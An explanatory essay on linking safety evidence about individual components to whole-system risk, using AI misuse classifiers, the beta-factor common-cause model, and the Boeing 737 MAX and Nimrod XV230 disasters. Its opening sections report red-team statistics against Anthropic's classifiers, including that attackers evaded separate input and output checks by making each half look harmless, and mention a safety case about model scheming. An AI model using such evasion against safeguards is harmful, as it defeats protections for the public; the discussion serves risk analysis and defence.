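# Joining assurance of technical components to system-level risk assessment in organisations that control AI

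## Component assurance, system-level risk and the organisation that must connect them

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, add safeguards to those models. Classifiers screen requests and answers for dangerous content, sandboxes limit what a model's code can reach, and monitoring tools flag suspicious use. Engineers can test each safeguard separately and report how well it works. But to decide whether to release a model, a company must judge how likely the whole system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. A company that knows its classifier blocks nearly all dangerous requests in tests, for example, must still work out what that result implies about the risk of release. Aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have worked for decades on using component test results to assess system-level risk, and AI companies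 have much less practice at it.

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives figures for classifiers that look in particular for requests that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against the next version, from January 2026, and found one high-risk vulnerability.

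That is good evidence about the classifier, but to estimate the risk, the company would also have to know how often people will attack. At one success per 198,000 attempts, a thousand attempts a year would yield about 0.005 successes and ten million would yield about 50. The test results don't show which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts are a fair sample of what attackers will do. A universal jailbreak, one method that works across many queries, could succeed thousands of times once people share it. Anthropic's testers had found none in the newer system, but according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the accompanying technical paper, no defence is perfectly robust and adversaries typically find ways round defences that used to work. The risk also depends on whether the answer a successful attacker gets is correct, whether they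 could have found it elsewhere, and whether they have the skill and materials to use it.

### Basic terms

The classifier is a component, which engineers can test by itself. The system is the components together with the people, procedures and surroundings they operate among. Here it includes the model, the classifier, the staff who investigate misuse, and the users, including hostile ones. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace many system failures to analysts who considered only the mechanism and the people in direct contact with it, and overlooked the wider social and technical setting.

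Assurance is evidence and argument that give justified confidence in a claim about a component or system. A typical claim would be that a shutdown mechanism fails no more than once in every million times it has to act. Testing alone cannot support the strongest claims. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the best prediction is that it has roughly an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing an aircraft suffers no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing, or some 115,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore supplement testing with detailed knowledge of the design, which gives them reason to think it contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of knowledge infeasible at present for machine learning,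 because a system's inner workings are produced by training rather than designed line by line.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For example, if a model keeps answering while its classifier is down, whether harm follows depends on who is asking. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the standard definition that Electropedia's *risk* (2013) reproduces from an international guide on safety standards. A system-level risk assessment covers both for the whole system. For example, it could estimate how likely a release is to help someone carry out a chemical attack within a year, and how many people such an attack could kill.

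A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A company might write one for a coding agent that only its own engineers use and whose work is reviewed. The controlling organisation is the one that builds, holds or deploys the system and has the power to restrict or stop it, as Anthropic does with Claude.

### Why the parts do not settle the matter

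Safety engineers call safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and cannot be determined from the parts alone. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) use the example of a valve in a plant. An engineer can learn how reliable the valve is by examining it, but whether the plant is safe depends on how the valve's behaviour relates to the other equipment and often to the world outside the plant. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe an emergent property more formally as one that has a compact description at the level of the composed system but becomes needlessly complicated to express in terms of components.

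Reliable parts can combine to cause an accident. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the craft crashed. According to Dulac and colleagues, the legs and the software both performed correctly, but the designers had failed to account for the interaction between them.

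Anthropic found a similar weakness in its first classifiers. One classifier checked the model's inputs and another checked its outputs, and some attackers made each look harmless when the whole exchange was harmful. A single classifier that checks both together cut successful attempts by more than half.

An unreliable component can be harmless in a well-designed system. In Anthropic's newer arrangement, a first stage that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate classifier. A flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without troubling users. The stronger classifier never sees what the first stage misses, so the design tolerates false alarms but not misses. Aircraft carriers similarly let even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing, and a mistaken abort means little more than another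 approach.

Component tests are still valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) judged AI components unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure in their own right. Kroll and colleagues consider good scores on safety or alignment benchmarks necessary for responsible design, but not sufficient to establish safety.

### Two safeguards and a shared cause

The most common way to combine the failure probabilities of components is to multiply them, but the result can be very misleading. For example, two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail on the same demand once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) only if their failures are independent.

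Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures from shared root causes. The probability that the shared cause defeats both safeguards is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also has an independent failure probability of 0.009, so both fail separately with probability 0.009², or 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. This is nearly eleven times the figure obtained by multiplying the two safeguards' overall failure probabilities, though their individual test results are the same.

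This is a simplified form of the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the model as perhaps the most common approach across industries. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately βp + ((1 − β)p)². The model assumes that a common cause makes every safeguard fail at once, so the same reasoning applies to a third safeguard.

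| Share of failures with a common cause | Two safeguards all fail once in | Three safeguards all fail once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 5,050 | 9,904 |
| 10% | 925 | 999 |
| 30% | 328 | 333 |

At a 10% share, the third safeguard adds almost no protection. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% helps far more, and engineers do that by separating the safeguards and using different kinds. Rausand and Lundteigen list features that link safeguards, including a common design, common software, the same maintenance staff, the same procedures and the same environment. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had made the same error on each one, leaving the O-rings off newly installed oil plugs.

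These percentages should not be applied directly to AI. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, yields a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors, so a tenth is the top of that range. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that even those scores seem somewhat arbitrary. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may share more of their blind spots than two pressure sensors do. Attackers add to the problem because they look for an input that defeats every component, whereas redundancy, as Dulac and colleagues stress, depends on components failing at random. However, Anthropic reports that its external classifier and a probe reading the model's internal activity each catch things the other misses. This is a reason to expect a lower beta, but it is not a measurement of one.

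A wrong figure here can also distort a decision based on it. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, the backup O-ring helped persuade managers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the primary ring failed. The primary ring did fail, and its failure caused the backup to fail too.

### What a join needs

A join is the step at which evidence about a component is used to judge system-level risk. It needs a stated chain from the component's property to the harm, assumptions that hold where the organisation uses the component, and someone with authority who receives the result.

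For the classifier, the chain might begin when a person with hostile intent asks the model for help. The classifier misses the request, the model gives an accurate answer that adds something the person lacked, and the person then builds and uses a weapon. The miss rate describes only the second of these steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about capability tests. Their results do not measure risk on their own, and companies have little guidance on how to include them in a wider risk model.

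Good component performance does not make a system safe if the assumption connecting the two is false. Kroll and colleagues describe a model used in the United States to allocate extra care to high-risk patients, which used healthcare costs as a proxy for how ill each patient was. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had explicitly worried about bias. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the error was in treating cost as a measure of need.

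Assumptions are harder to keep track of, because they often aren't passed on when a component is used in a new setting. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to reuse a real safety case in an invented company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants an agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its product code. In the original safety case, Google DeepMind claimed that scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, could not lead to severe harm in any deployment inside Google.

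RobotCorp could not rely on the claim. It depended on Google's own oversight, which customers do not get when they buy the model. Reviewers also took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, far above RobotCorp's limit of $10 million, and the case contained unresolved objections. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply component safety cases with explicit conditions of use, as suppliers of safety-related parts for cars, railways and industrial plant already do. Their example fits Bloomfield and Rushby's broader observation that identifying assumptions about the environment is often the most difficult and fault-prone part of engineering a system.

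The result then has to reach a risk owner, the named person who is accountable for the risk and can act on it. Kroll and colleagues recount that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the O-ring problem before the Challenger launch, but the organisation failed to bring that knowledge together. Internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether risk controls work, can also fail to connect technical findings to overall risk. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), audits of technical safeguards depend on other work to determine how much risk those safeguards must handle and whether deployment should go ahead at all. Audits of governance can become "disconnected from technical reality".

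Receiving a document also does not mean understanding it. A chief executive may defer to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker keep a register recording how well they understand each part of the argument and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If the decision depends on something they don't understand, they must close the gap, hand it to someone else with a recorded justification, or treat it as a reason not to decide. The team devised tests of this understanding but had not yet tried them, so their practical value remains unknown.

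### Three possible answers

Kroll and colleagues argue that an organisation that controls an AI system can connect the assurance of its components to a sound assessment of the whole, using existing methods that start from the whole system and work down to its components. They hold that real AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment", and that the field has mostly failed to learn the lessons of accident research about incentives, communication and the interaction of parts. They expect this approach to improve the management of risk, but hold that no intervention ever removes risk completely.

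Another answer is yes, but only for bounded uses. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes systems by whether they have a specific purpose. If a system has one, analysts can identify the possible harms, quantify them and work out how dependable each part must be. For a general-purpose language model that does whatever a person at a computer might do, correctness is hard to specify and check. In the RobotCorp exercise, the safety argument likewise looked impossible to make for general use of the model across the company. It became feasible only after the team confined the model to a coding role, added controls around it and narrowed the decision from deploying the model to investing further in safeguards. However, the company was fictional, and the team had little evidence that the new controls would work.

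Organisations cannot yet join component assurance to system-level risk assessment, at least for general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues list several unsolved problems: how to combine test results, usage data and incident reports into one risk model, how to judge controls without a long operating record, and how to add up harms as different as a cyberattack and a violation of privacy. They also warn that a safety case can give false comfort when its writers cannot foresee the hazards.

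Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can list the hazards of a system whose users choose the task. For conventional control software, analysts ask what happens if each output is late, wrong or missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding questions for AI, such as what happens if the output "is a lie" or "is biased". With a general-purpose model, even a correct output may be hazardous because of who asked for it.

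## The Boeing 737 MAX: a component changed after its hazard was classified

Civil aviation relies on an airliner having a known set of functions, such as climbing, braking and keeping the cabin pressurised, to join component evidence to system-level risk. Engineers list these functions, work out how each could fail, and limit how often each failure may happen. Boeing applied this process to a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), for the 737 MAX, which the US regulator certified in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS had repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

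### How a severity class becomes a design requirement

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, describes the current method in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A manufacturer starts with a functional hazard assessment, a systematic examination of what the aircraft and its systems do. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They then class each failure by severity, and each class has a maximum average probability per flight hour.

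| Class | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

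The one-in-a-billion limit goes back to the British certification of Concorde. The regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all such failures together. It then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the ceiling equally among them, so each was limited to one in a billion. The tenth and the hundred were both rough guesses. The FAA keeps the resulting figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

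Designers then pass the limit down to the parts. Suppose a catastrophe requires two parts to fail, and one of them can fail without anyone noticing. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this part has already failed, the other may fail no more than about once in a million flight hours, because 0.001 × 0.000001 is one in a billion. The engineers who choose the second part can design and test against that figure. Complex software has too many possible states to test exhaustively, so the severity class determines how rigorous its development process has to be.

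A design must not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when the agency certified the MAX, told manufacturers to assume that any single component could fail on any flight.

The safety assessment therefore depends heavily on classifying each failure correctly. A failure classed as major is allowed about ten times in a million flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as one classed as catastrophic. A design that relies on a single sensor can also pass if the sensor's failure is classed as major, but not if it is classed as catastrophic.

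### How Boeing classed MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, or tailplane, to bring the nose down. It worked automatically while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis after the crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not and moved the tailplane as far as it could. Boeing classed this hazard as major in normal flight, reasoning that pilots would readily notice the movement, could hold the aircraft level with the control column or the trim switches, and would follow the existing procedure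 for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. The classification therefore depended on how pilots would behave as well as on what MCAS would do.

A second calculation made the requirement easier to meet. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification at the FAA's request. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes an MCAS failure that Boeing classed as hazardous, with a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by one in a thousand, the probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (the range of conditions in which it can fly). The failure itself could then be as frequent as one in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing which flight tests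 to run and did not belong in this calculation.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight tests it found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. Air exerts less force on a tailplane at low speed, so the tailplane has to move further to have the same effect. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, said MCAS had changed from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

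Boeing's safety analysis of the MCAS software used Revision C of the requirements, which covered only high speeds. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and concluded that the low-speed values did not require a new assessment.

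The NTSB reports, however, that after Boeing decided to change MCAS in March 2016, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator, and the classification stayed the same. Those simulator tests were incomplete, which was part of the problem.

### One sensor and several alarms

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either could activate MCAS. The system did not compare the two readings, and its authority was not limited enough to keep the effects of a false reading within its assigned hazard class.

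In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. On a real flight, that reading would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much clearer problem than the accident crews did. This was a common-cause failure, because the same faulty sensor activated MCAS and distracted the pilots Boeing was relying on to stop it.

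Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights, which commonly allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three to react. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees a second, so the tailplane would move just over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures. A NASA study of working airline pilots had measured substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, and the three-second allowance dates from when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

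MCAS could also activate more than once. If a pilot used the trim switches to correct the tailplane and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would move the tailplane again five seconds later. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would retrim the aircraft each time. But if the crew only partly corrected each movement, the error would build up.

Boeing might also have caught the problem in its analysis of the whole aircraft, which covered a complete failure of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other. Boeing treated this combination as the worst case and already considered it catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It never evaluated a false reading from one sensor alone, which is far more likely and which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

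The certification rules encouraged this gap. Because the MAX was a modified version of an existing aircraft, Boeing had to assess what it had changed and whatever the changes affected. The sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to assess how they affected MCAS. The panel recommended that the FAA extend the rules to "areas affecting a change".

### The two accidents

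Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right throughout the flight. In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, but only partly for the last few.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. The captain cut electrical power to the stabiliser trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it again. Although this crew overcame the fault, the NTSB found that its response, like those of the crews in the two accidents, differed from what Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard.

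After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include the symptoms of a false sensor reading and an instruction to cut off the stabiliser trim and leave it off. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board. Its left sensor had read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew appear to have used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the tailplane once more.

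MCAS first moved the tailplane for ten seconds on one accident flight and nine on the other. At 0.27 degrees a second, that is roughly two and a half degrees, more than double what Boeing had expected a crew to face. With the electric trim off, pilots had to turn a wheel by hand to move the tailplane. The force needed rises with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce it.

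### Divided knowledge

At Boeing, each system team both designed its system and assessed its safety. The panel could not establish whether an independent safety group coordinated the assessments. Engineers recorded their assumptions in internal "coordination sheets", separately from the system's requirements. The panel saw no obvious feedback loop to check that these assumptions stayed valid as the design changed.

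Like most aviation regulators, the FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of aircraft. The FAA delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans at the outset and more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

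The employees in Boeing's unit were well placed to notice problems but could not easily raise them. If they had difficulty with an issue, they had to try to resolve it inside the unit before involving FAA experts. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on them.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups each received only part of the information about it, and nobody with the power to stop the design had a full account of how a faulty sensor could lead to a crash. Boeing sent the agency a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and kept the detailed assumptions in its own files. Some certification documents never described the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing's draft operating manual for pilots mentioned MCAS, but the final version did not, so the FAA board that evaluates pilot training did not fully understand the function.

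The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not object to delegation, provided the regulator stays engaged. It also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX could count as a modified 737. It warned that complying with every rule does not guarantee safety.

Congressional investigators were harsher. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the investigators also blamed production pressures and a "culture of concealment". The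 two accounts point to different remedies. More openness would have given the FAA the facts, but its engineers would still have had to recognise what a single false reading could do, and the rules did not direct them to look for this.

### What changed in the rules

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress directed the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting technical details, failure modes and the time pilots need to respond. The FAA did this in its 2024 guidance. Under that guidance, a manufacturer that relies on crew action should verify that the warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. It should also consider what happens if they don't. The guidance lists the failure of a sensor that feeds several systems as a possible common cause, and states that crew action should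 not replace sound design.

These changes address the MCAS case directly, but manufacturers may use other methods to show that they comply. Analysts may also still assume that the crew will respond correctly if a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. The NTSB had asked for robust tools to validate such assumptions, and the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew error.

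The guidance accompanied a new regulation, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) describes. The MAX influenced the regulation less than it influenced the guidance. The regulation mainly aims to apply the same criteria to different aircraft systems and to limit the danger from failures that nobody notices when they occur. In both MAX accidents, by contrast, the faulty sensor set off alarms around take-off. The regulation responds to NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014. European regulators had adopted part of the same package in 2003, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the American delay let manufacturers in the United States use "geriatric guidance".

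The panel also wanted manufacturers to have a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to influence their work. It suggested a safety management system, an organisation-wide process for finding hazards and controlling risks, as one way to achieve this. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extends the requirement for such a system to companies that hold production certificates, among others.

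### What the method needs and general-purpose AI lacks

The Concorde calculation started from a known accident rate and divided it among a hundred failure conditions. Neither step has an equivalent for a general-purpose AI model, because there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to take a starting rate and nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could contribute to one.

The method also needs failure rates for the parts. Aircraft engineers can often take these from similar equipment with years of service, though the FAA warns that the data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. AI developers replace their models much more often than airlines replace aircraft, so a record of past failures may describe a model that is no longer in use. A rate per flight hour is informative because flights are much alike, but requests to an AI model are not. The FAA's definition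 of outside events that can affect an aircraft also excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, whereas deliberate attacks are the main threat to an AI company's misuse classifiers.

Aviation engineers use a substitute for software failure rates: they write down what the software must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. AI developers cannot currently do the same for a trained model. Aviation also offers no way to quantify human error, which matters to any AI company that relies on its staff to catch what its automated safeguards miss.

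The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic is easier to transfer, because it needs no failure rate. A company can assume that its classifier has failed and ask what else would prevent a dangerous answer from leading to harm. It can also reassess a hazard whenever it changes a component, as the FAA's guidance recommends during a design's development. But a reassessment can miss hazards that arise under conditions it doesn't test, as Boeing's simulator sessions showed.

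## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case divided among three organisations

Manufacturers modified the Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), for decades before anyone wrote a safety case for it. Three organisations then spent nearly four years producing one. On 2 September 2006, eighteen months after they finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed it properly.

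The Secretary of State for Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and his findings were published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

### Fuel and a hot duct

Three design changes over about twenty years created the danger. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air for starting the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit that drew on the same duct, which kept the duct hot throughout a flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. If a tank overflowed during refuelling, a valve released the excess fuel outside the aircraft, and some of it could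 run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. Inside, it could reach pipes at 400 degrees in a bay with no fire detection or suppression.

In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave describes how quickly the fire developed. The first warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. The crew sent a mayday and turned towards Kandahar, but they could not reach the fire. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet.

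Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, so they worked from photographs and recording equipment. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the fuel was equally likely to have come from an overflow or a leaking pipe coupling. Haddon-Cave, who had newer evidence, thought an overflow was more likely. BAE Systems, which had taken over the Nimrod's manufacturers, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. However, Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, and a safety case should have covered fuel reaching the duct from either source.

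If the fuel did come from an overflow, every part may have worked as its designers intended. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator the ministry set up after the accident, points out that the valve was meant to release fuel and the duct to carry hot air. The valve and duct were dangerous only in combination, like the Mars Polar Lander's legs and software.

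### How the three organisations signed off the work

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

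BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that it had not finished dealing with them, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk category. The two groups overlapped, and both included hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

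The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had given the work to a relatively junior person with little supervision. QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

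The project team then had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the team's safety manager had assessed hazards himself in a "slapdash" way and did not tell his superiors when he realised he had overlooked important matters. The review also concluded that he should never have had to manage the project with so little guidance.

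The manufacturer, the customer and an independent adviser all approved the safety case, but the customer and the adviser did so without reading the reports. Both relied on what the manufacturer told them, so one misleading presentation misled them both. Adding another reviewer who did not read the reports would not have helped.

### What the safety case got wrong

The safety case also described the aircraft inaccurately. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that made a fire seem less likely or easier to control.

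| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout a flight |
| Insulation kept the surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was partly in poor condition |
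| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The first error was especially harmful because a reader who believed the aircraft could put out a fire had less reason to ask how one might start.

RAF crews and mechanics could have corrected much of this. They knew that the duct was hot in flight and that couplings leaked. Experience in service had also shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought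 this should have been a "wake up call".

BAE Systems had the design records and hazard analyses, the crews and mechanics knew how the aircraft flew and what condition it was in, and the project team had the authority to demand more work. Analyses of the components existed, but no one both understood the whole aircraft and had authority over it. The project team could have asked the other two groups for what it lacked, and Haddon-Cave criticised the team because it "outsourced its thinking".

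### A document in place of an inquiry

Haddon-Cave traces these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who assumed this used the safety case to document what they believed they already knew, without seriously asking whether the aircraft was safe.

The assumption was weaker than it sounded, because a long record of safe flight is evidence about an aircraft only in the condition and use in which it built up that record. The permanent refuelling equipment, the last of the three design changes, dated only from about 1989, after more than half of the Nimrod's service. The RAF also began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s, when it was ageing and harder to maintain.

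Haddon-Cave calls the result "paper safety" and found it in military safety cases generally. Consultants wrote long documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but rarely whether the argument was right. In 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began, Lord Cullen reported similar complaints from his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

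Budget cuts made careful work less likely. A 1998 report on the Nimrod warned of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. According to *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the review that covers those years, the conflict became markedly worse. The defence logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years during repeated reorganisations. A former senior officer told the review that people who wanted promotion had once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

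The review blames both individuals and the organisation. It strongly criticises ten people, including two former heads of defence logistics. But Haddon-Cave rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure. He found it hard to work out, among all the committees, who was responsible for the aircraft's safety, and replacing the ten people would not have settled that.

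### A named person and an independent regulator

The government announced its response in December 2009. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists its three main subjects as a new military aviation authority, changes to airworthiness management, and the ministry's relationship with industry. The Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. The new authority began work on 1 April 2010.

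The most important change for individuals was the creation of duty holders, named people who are personally responsible for risk to life in a defined area of military flying. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, they are legally accountable for keeping that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. In British safety law, a risk is as low as reasonably practicable when reducing it further would take money or effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The Authority's *RA 1210* also gives duty holders a personal duty of care towards everyone their operations affect. The commander of an air base can be a duty holder, and more senior officers hold the same kind of responsibility for wider areas.

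Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter safety cases, written in-house with a major role for crews and mechanics. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases" to make clear that they were meant to manage risk and that nobody should assume safety at the start. The government rejected the new name but kept much of the idea. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them to think.

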